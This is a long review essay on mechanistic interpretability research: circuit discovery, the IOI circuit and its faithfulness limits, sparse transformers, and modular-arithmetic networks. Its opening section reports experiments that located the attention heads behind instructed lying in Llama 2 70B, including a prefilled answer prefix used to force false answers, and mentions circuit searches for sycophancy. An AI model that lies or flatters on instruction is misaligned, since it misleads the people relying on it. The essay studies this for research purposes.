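Requiring a single-token answer is a problem in both versions. A seller can mislead a customer without saying anything false, for example by replying that the car passed its inspection last year. The first word of that reply could also begin an honest one. There is also no single honest reply to compare it with, and if two replies differ in length, the words at the same position soon stop corresponding. Forcing the model to say yes or no would solve these problems, but it would also rule out omission and misplaced emphasis,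 which are common ways to mislead people.

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, either to be honest or to lie about simple statements. To rule out wrong answers caused by ignorance, they kept only statements that a smaller model judged correctly with a probability above 85%. When told to lie, the model often wrote filler before "True", so they started its answer with phrases such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The next token was then usually "True" or "False". The honest and lying instructions had different lengths, and the researchers patched only the last 25 positions of the prompt, where the wording was the same.

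With these adjustments, copying activations from the honest run into five layers of the lying run raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Patching just 46 attention heads in those layers, under 1% of the model's total, raised accuracy further on the set of scientific facts used to choose the heads. The effect also appeared with several other prompts and subjects, though it was weaker on some. This is good causal evidence about how the model follows an order to give wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about deception, because the person giving the order knows that the answers will be false.

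Matching the format of the comparison prompts matters for some other safety-relevant behaviours too. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to look for circuits behind sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When the comparison prompts were ordinary web text instead, the resulting intervention had no effect. For toxic language, however, unrelated harmless text worked well as a comparison. Matched prompts therefore matter most when a behaviour consists of choosing a particular answer.

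Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who built the *CircuitKIT* software library for circuit research, say the difficulty of constructing good prompt pairs has largely confined the field to its standard tasks. Of the library's 13 search methods, 11 require such pairs.

### How a task becomes standard

Prompt pairs don't seem to be the whole explanation, because researchers have used the same tasks to test a method that works without such pairs. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) add noise to every component at once and learn which ones affect the model's output most when disturbed, so they need no altered prompt. They tested this method mainly on GPT-2, using IOI and greater-than, and said that they chose these tasks "for fair comparison with previous work".

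Researchers have reasons besides comparison to reuse a task, including existing code and teaching material. The IOI researchers released their code with a notebook that reproduced key results, and added features to EasyTransformer, Neel Nanda's free library. They encouraged newcomers to investigate the parts of IOI that remained unexplained, and advertised a research programme that Redwood would run in January 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide uses IOI sentences to teach readers how to choose prompts, and also recommends a training course called ARENA. Seth and colleagues' library includes IOI as a built-in task that users can select with one word, and seven of its 13 search methods have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

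A new researcher can therefore start on IOI within minutes and at almost no cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran all their experiments on a laptop. They wrote that IOI had "the right shape" for their study of errors because it had one-token answers, a template they could vary, both successes and failures, and earlier work to compare with.

Researchers who reuse a standard task also inherit its flaws. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used eight objects from the original IOI lists, which earlier researchers had treated as interchangeable. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone handed over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The pair noticed this difference only while analysing their results.

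The same few tasks recur in much of the recent work on finding circuits. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a faster search on IOI, greater-than and docstrings. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which tries to make circuits more stable, uses IOI, greater-than and a harder version of IOI. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions as established tasks for the field. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses IOI without the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. These papers are not a random sample, but they cover several kinds of method.

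### The value of a known answer

A good reason to keep using these tasks is that researchers can check new search methods on them. On IOI, they can compare the circuit a method finds with the published one, whereas on an unexplained behaviour they have no way to tell whether the circuit is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues, for example, wanted to save time and memory by storing numbers less precisely. When they did this for the whole model, the search became much worse at recovering the known IOI circuit, a problem they could easily have missed without a known circuit. They therefore kept full precision for the component under test.

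Published circuits are imperfect answer keys, though. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits, including IOI, greater-than and acronyms, and asked it to work out what each component did. Its explanations often agreed with the human ones, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

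In one test, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform indirect object identification (IOI) with a circuit they had specified in advance. They therefore knew the correct circuit, but the model was artificial.

For the main part of their benchmark, they chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and added two kinds of multiple-choice question to cover less-studied tasks. They warned that reusing the same tasks could lead researchers to improve their methods only on a narrow range of inputs. One of the multiple-choice tasks uses real school science questions. GPT-2 small gets nearly all of these wrong, so the wider choice of tasks also requires larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a research competition, uses the same four tasks and adds a fifth for one part of the contest.

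Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, found an example of the problem Mueller and colleagues had warned about. They tried to explain how a model answered individual questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A standard faithfulness score is

(circuit − altered) / (full model − altered)

where each term measures how strongly the right answer wins, and "altered" means the full model's result on the altered prompt. On IOI the score usually falls between 0 and 1. On one marketing question, however, the full model scored −0.04, the altered prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The two values in the denominator were so close together that the faithfulness score came out above 2, as if the circuit explained more than twice the model's behaviour.

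The standard search also performed poorly. On astronomy questions, it did better than random selection only once it included about a quarter of the model's connections. Wu and Barez then changed the score and searched over paraphrases of each question. Their circuits recovered about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question with 1.3% of its connections. Much of the difficulty had come from the search method, which had looked adequate on the standard tasks.

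## How well do the explanations of simple language tasks hold up?

Few explanations of a language task have had as much testing as the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Wang and colleagues summarised what GPT-2 small does with "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps:

1. Find the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
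3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The task is narrower than it sounds. The model only has to score "Mary" above "John", however unlikely both names are. It does so in 99.3% of the template sentences, and gives the right name an average probability of 49%.

### The 26 heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues found the 26 in their circuit by working backwards from the output. They looked for heads that directly changed the scores of the two names, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on. For each link they used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

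| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from both Johns |
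| Name mover | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are disabled |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three heads would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

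The mechanism also differs from the three-step rule, which involves dropping a name. The network mostly steers attention away from a position in the sentence instead. The heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on where the first "John" is, not which name it is. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had little effect.

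Disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup heads, unexpectedly took over their function. Someone who had run only that experiment might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Disabling any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but disabling all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore explain how information about names moves through the network, but other parts of the network also do necessary work that remains unexplained.

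### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside the circuit at its average activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. People usually cite this figure, but a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came even closer to the full model. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

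Suppose a model does the same job twice, in two parallel sets of heads. A circuit containing only one set would be perfectly faithful and still miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and comparing what remained:

gap = |*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

Here *K* is the set of removed heads and *F* is the average logit difference. The gap stayed small when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they built *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

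A stricter check came from causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research developed partly in response to the IOI work. The researcher states which information should matter at each connection, then replaces everything else with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should survive. Variengien, one of the IOI paper's authors, ran two versions on samples of 100:

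| What the test preserved | Share of the original logit difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads, with MLPs free to act on every path between them | 50% | 57 points |
| Only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit | 22% | 64 points |

The standard deviations measure how much the result varied between examples. With 100 examples, the standard error of each average is only about six points, so the drop from 87% is real. The variation means that the circuit accounts for some sentences far better than others. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model.

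Part of the drop comes from using activations from a random sentence as replacements, which disrupts a model more than using averages. The test also checks paths instead of whole heads. In the original faithfulness test, the name movers could still receive correct information from the induction heads by routes that the explanation doesn't mention. Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably one of the best small descriptions available, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, but not enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

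That seems fair to the paper, but the 87% figure was also generous because it compares averages, so a sentence on which the circuit overshoots can cancel one on which it undershoots. The circuit does noticeably worse if one measures the size of the error on each sentence and then averages those errors.

Percentages of this kind can mislead even when nothing cancels. Suppose guessing gives a loss (prediction error) of 10, the full model gets 2.1, and a proposed explanation gets 2.6. The explanation recovers (10 − 2.6)/(10 − 2.1), or 94%, of the improvement. But a model a hundred times smaller might also reach 2.6. If the behaviour being studied appears only in the most capable models, an explanation could recover 94% of the improvement and still miss that behaviour entirely.

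Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three statistical tests to IOI and five other circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other about half the time. The independence test checks whether, once the circuit is removed, the rest of the network's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test checks whether removing each connection in the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

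| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits written by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These standards are demanding. A circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference explains a good deal, but it will probably score lower than the full model on most sentences and so fail equivalence. Shi and colleagues also found that the four circuits from trained models were far from random collections of components. But they could remove a fifth of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model, so the published versions were not the best of their size.

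### Sentences the rule gets wrong

An explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives Mary the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase.

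This is a modest success for the explanation. One of the researchers found the weakness after about an hour's thought, and they accepted that someone could have found it without the circuit.

The same result counts against the three-step rule. When both names are repeated, the rule drops both and leaves no name to output. A model that followed it exactly would have to guess and would be wrong about half the time, but GPT-2 small was right in more than three-quarters of cases.

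A milder version of the test lowered the model's accuracy only from 95.4% to 94.5% over 128 matched pairs of sentences. In this version, John and Mary go to "Mary Park" instead of "Cedar Park", so both names again occur twice. The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they respond to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Detecting a repetition is therefore not enough to suppress a name, and the published account doesn't fully explain what else is necessary.

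Experiments in 2024 on other prompts that break the rule's assumptions support the same conclusion. GPT-2 small still used all the components of the original circuit, with some additional input connections. The circuit thus holds up better than the rule people use to summarise it, which fails to predict the model's behaviour on such prompts.

The rule gives the wrong answer for some sentences. In one, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives the skates to someone. Bob and Charlie are both named twice, so the rule picks Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Charlie". One sentence can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the model can identify a recipient in ways the rule doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues explained a narrower skill, picking the unrepeated name in sentences built from 15 templates.

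The rule also treats all names alike, but the model's accuracy depends on which names appear. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one in 1.35% of the nine million sentences from one template family. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the logit difference averages 0.02, so the two names score almost equally. For other recipients, it averages about 1.8. GPT-2 medium fails on only 0.044% of the same sentences and GPT-2 large on 0.064%.

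The error rate of 1.35% is small, and it belongs to the full model rather than the circuit. Still, neither the rule nor the list of heads gives any reason to expect errors with Lisa and Katie. An explanation of average success may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how a model manages a task. It is much less useful for predicting where the model will fail, which is usually the aim in safety work.

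### One task, several circuits

Circuit searches begin with a set of examples and return one circuit for all of them. They score how much each connection matters on each example, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. If the model handles some of the examples differently from others, the averaging hides the difference.

Rai and colleagues, who had found that circuits often fail to carry over between variants of IOI, showed how thoroughly it can be hidden. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two unrelated tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and then on an equal mixture of the two:

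| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores very well on both tasks, and a researcher couldn't tell from those scores that it combines two mechanisms, each of which explains only one of the tasks. But 98% of its connections also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. A faithful circuit may therefore contain several mechanisms, in which case a researcher who interprets it as one algorithm is describing something the model doesn't have.

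Even within a single task, researchers can accidentally mix variants that rely on different circuits. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on the first item but only 0.27 on the eighth.

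When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, so the 86 pairs don't establish 86 cases of separate mechanisms. Each circuit also contained only the top 5% of connections, so a connection that both variants use could be missing from one circuit because it ranked just below the cutoff. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. Four of them were pairs of IOI variants, with at least one in each model.

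At the other extreme, all nine pairs of variants transferred both ways on sequence completion, the copying task for which researchers first described induction heads. The problem affects some simple tasks more than others, and IOI appears to be among the worse cases.

Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the examples before looking for circuits. They grouped examples on which the same connections mattered, without using information about which variant each example came from. The groups largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. Sorting also means that someone has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

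### Components that recur

If every template needed its own circuit and every task its own set of heads, a complete collection of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives the best reason to think that different tasks share components.

They first looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and found all its types of component. They then studied a task called Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 were the same, even though the tasks seem to have little in common.

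Both mechanisms also have heads that detect a repeated word ("John" in one task, "pencil" in the other) and mover heads that copy an answer from earlier in the text. They differ mainly in what happens between these two stages. In IOI, inhibition heads direct the movers away from the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects a different group directs them towards the object in the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked that group from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads nearby had no effect.

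GPT-2 medium normally gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues made four heads behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also changed in the way the IOI circuit predicted. This result is more persuasive than the overlap figure because the researchers used what they learned on one task to predict the effect of an intervention on another.

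The extent of the reuse is less clear. Both tasks involve choosing one item from a short list and copying it, so they are more similar than their wording suggests. But the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with IOI. The figure of 25 out of 32 also depends on which heads are counted as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

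The circuit is also not identical in the larger model, GPT-2 medium. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small seem to lower the scores of all names, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes. In GPT-2 medium, a single negative head attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, and this head contributes more to the logit difference than any other.

In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the overall algorithm for tasks such as IOI also stays the same as training continues, although the heads that perform a particular function can change. The algorithm therefore seems to carry over from one model to the next. Researchers may have to locate the heads again each time, but knowing what to look for still saves them considerable work.

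### Training models to have simpler circuits

All these circuits come from models that nobody designed to be readable. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every part of the running list of activations, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model instead of the analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

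The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model by searching for the smallest set of components that could still do the task while all the others were fixed at their average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same general prediction error.

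Small circuits made it possible to explain a mechanism down to its individual weights. For the quotation marks, the whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron in the same MLP is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.
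4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues could not say how their network set the cell that tracked quotations, or whether the network used it. The task here, ten years later, is just as easy, but the explanation is much better because a reader can follow the computation from the input to the answer.

The circuit for closing nested lists allowed a more demanding test, which was to predict the model's mistakes. To decide between one closing bracket and two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did in both the pruned circuit and the complete model. They could also cause mistakes by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Very long lists caused mistakes in dense models of similar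 ability too, which suggests that these models use a similar method.

Gao and colleagues chose those three tasks for close study because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of researcher time on each. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers had not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They considered their faithfulness test imperfect and thought full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

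In 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on three tasks in English and found reason to worry about that last point. Sparse models generally had smaller circuits, though on one task the difference was slight and appeared in only some of the models. The circuits also looked interpretable. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task that no model had learned, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a short clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

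The larger circuit for the nonsense task is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that pruning needs more nodes to produce a behaviour that the network doesn't already have. But 30 nodes is still very few. A search can create a mechanism as well as uncover one by choosing which parts of a network to switch off. Earlier work on images found something similar, as selected parts of a network performed well even when all its weights were random.

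The pruned circuits for real tasks had related faults. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last word to the person's name, as expected. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining components ignored everything except names. Some nodes even changed meaning. For example, one responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

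The most serious fault was that many of the circuits did not generalise beyond the kind of examples used to find them. In a simplified version of IOI, the model had to end a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", the pronoun that matches the first person. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only same-gender pairs distinguish these methods. On such pairs the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have matched the first person. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits were small and accurate on the pruning examples but gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on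 same-gender pairs, which shows that they followed a different rule from the full model.

Some of this may be due to choices made in the replication. The researcher set switched-off components to zero because this gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues had used, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Another possible cause was a step that rescales activations near the end of the network, which can magnify a weak signal once pruning has removed the others. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits much larger, and it improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

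According to the researcher, these results show a flaw in the pruning and are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. They also don't undermine the bracket predictions, since Gao and colleagues confirmed the long-list failure on a model they had not pruned. The claim about size does need checking again, because nobody knows how much of the 16-fold difference will remain until someone repeats the comparison with a pruning method that keeps circuits faithful.

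## Does arithmetic in a small network explain arithmetic in a large one?

GPT-2 small does many things besides copying names, which makes it hard to explain any one of them completely. A network that learns a single calculation avoids this problem. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer only to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Given 100 and 50, it should answer 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs, so the researchers could check every one.

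### Addition as rotation

The network's method resembles reading a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. On a 12-hour clock, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle. An hour is 30°, so 10 becomes *A* = 300° and 3 becomes *B* = 90°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, here (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).
2. Add the angles with two trigonometric identities:
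   - cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
   - sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B* = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
3. Score every possible answer by cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), where *C* is the answer's own angle. The answer 1, at 30°, matches exactly and scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network separates answers more clearly by using five circles that space the numbers differently. On one of them, each number is 14 positions past the one before, and an answer that is one too high scores only 0.71. An answer that is eight too high still scores 0.998 on that circle, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one position short of a full turn. But on another circle,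 where the spacing is 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

The network learned this trigonometric method without being taught it, and the evidence that it uses the method was unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, whereas the IOI circuit did worse than the full model when researchers isolated it.

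The explanation also helped with a puzzle called grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right, but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly began to get them right too. They measured how well the network did at each stage with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The circles started to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump. The jump came when weight decay (a training rule that shrinks weights) removed the memorised answers. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. In the same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) mathematically derived a solution for a simpler network, made up of the same kind of waves.

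The account was weaker on how individual neurons multiply sines by cosines. Nanda and colleagues showed that formulas of the right kind fit 433 of the 512 neurons well. These fits describe what the neurons output but don't explain how they produce it. Exactly how a trained network uses its waves to get the answer was still an open question three years later in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026).

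### Clocks and pizzas

A small change to the network seemed to produce a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method above the Clock and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. The second network also placed numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles.

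The midpoint between two numbers on a clock can identify their sum because each sum has its own line through the centre, and the midpoints of all pairs with that sum lie on it. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4, and their midpoints lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. The pairs 11 and 5 and 10 and 4, for example, have the same midpoint but different sums.

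Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test for the Pizza method. If a network uses midpoints, its score for the right answer should fall as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and the fixed-attention network's score did. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. One circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs and three circles gave it for 91%, so the network evidently uses some circles to handle pairs that others get wrong.

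Many networks used neither method in a clean form. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Anyone who generalised from a single network would have been wrong about most of the others.

Clock and Pizza may not be two separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both are versions of a more general strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each circle still groups numbers that lie near each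 other on it. The right answer is the one that falls in the right group on every circle.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of the original Clock networks and one of the Pizza networks and examined the inputs to their neurons. In both, the inputs formed a nearly identical disc, the shape produced by adding points rather than angles. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock does not arise in practice. If they are right, the 2023 explanation had the correct components and output but got an intermediate step wrong.

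Zhong and colleagues measured how little the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, and got 0.85 for their Clock network and 0.17 for their Pizza network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reached at least 0.976 on the same measure. A value that high is consistent with a Clock, but also with a third arrangement that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found in networks that receive the two numbers separately. The 2026 paper also shows that a good fit can easily mislead, since the waves of the Clock formula explain 81% of the variance in an artificial Pizza network. Researchers agree about the waves, but after nearly four years they still disagree about what the network does with them.

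### Multiplying permutations

A second dispute concerned the multiplication of permutations. A permutation is a reordering of a list, and a list of five items has 120 of them. Multiplying two permutations means applying the first and then the second. This and modular addition are both group operations, so a method that works for one might work for all group operations.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a method that a network could use to combine two permutations. The network turns each permutation into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score, or logit, to the permutation whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the one in Nanda and colleagues' paper. The theory predicted two patterns that explained 85% of the variance in the network's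 logits, and removing the rest did not hurt the network's performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the same experiment and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in one trivial case. They thought that most of its neurons check simple facts about the result, such as whether item 1 has ended up in fifth place. For five items there are 25 such facts, which together identify the permutation. They argued that most of the evidence for matrices fitted their own account equally well, and some of their experiments gave results that the matrix account did not predict. For example, the network's loss fell when they made its neurons output the absolute value of negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

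Both teams had the complete list of inputs, a tiny network and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. Both had also run interventions that seemed to confirm their explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be working in the way Stander's team had described, and the results still seemed to support that description. An intervention can refute an explanation, but a result that agrees with the explanation is weaker support than it appears.

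Wu and colleagues therefore used a harder test. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. The researchers wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is bad, the guarantee is still true but useless, such as "at least 0%".

The program based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. The program based on Wu and colleagues' own explanation, which combines the regularities that both earlier teams had noticed, guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. Their explanation also solved a puzzle from the first paper. Networks learn one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size because the more common kind needs at least 25 neurons and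 the other needs at least 100.

For about half of the networks, though, the new explanation also guaranteed close to nothing. Inspection showed that many of these work differently, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half. They also acknowledge that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, so a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence that an earlier explanation is false.

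### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, applies a similar standard to even smaller networks. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

ARC defines explaining a model as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, instead of running it on examples and counting the mistakes. One test is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A stricter test adds up, in bits, how surprising each unlikely-looking fact about the weights used in the explanation is, along with any part of the accuracy that remains surprising afterwards. The explanation is complete if the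 total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With two numbers, the task is to find the smaller one, and a model with 10 parameters gets it wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its decision depends on *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the inputs and the positive weights *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions. In four regions, the larger weight always moves the decision towards the right answer. In the other two, the weights have to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. That mismatch predicts the observed error rate almost exactly. The explanation takes about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two near-matches, and ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation.

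The model for lists of ten numbers has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest input, and another the amount by which the latest input raised that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one position left out, which gives the second-largest number when the largest is in that position. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC could not work out, and the partial account is not enough to estimate the model's accuracy adequately.

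Several readers attempted the challenge. One found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the maximum appeared, fitted four of the neurons well. Another found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and described the network's internal state as following a spiral whose angle encodes the position of the answer. Both accounts relied at least partly on patterns observed while the model ran, and neither reader had derived the accuracy from the weights when they posted their findings.

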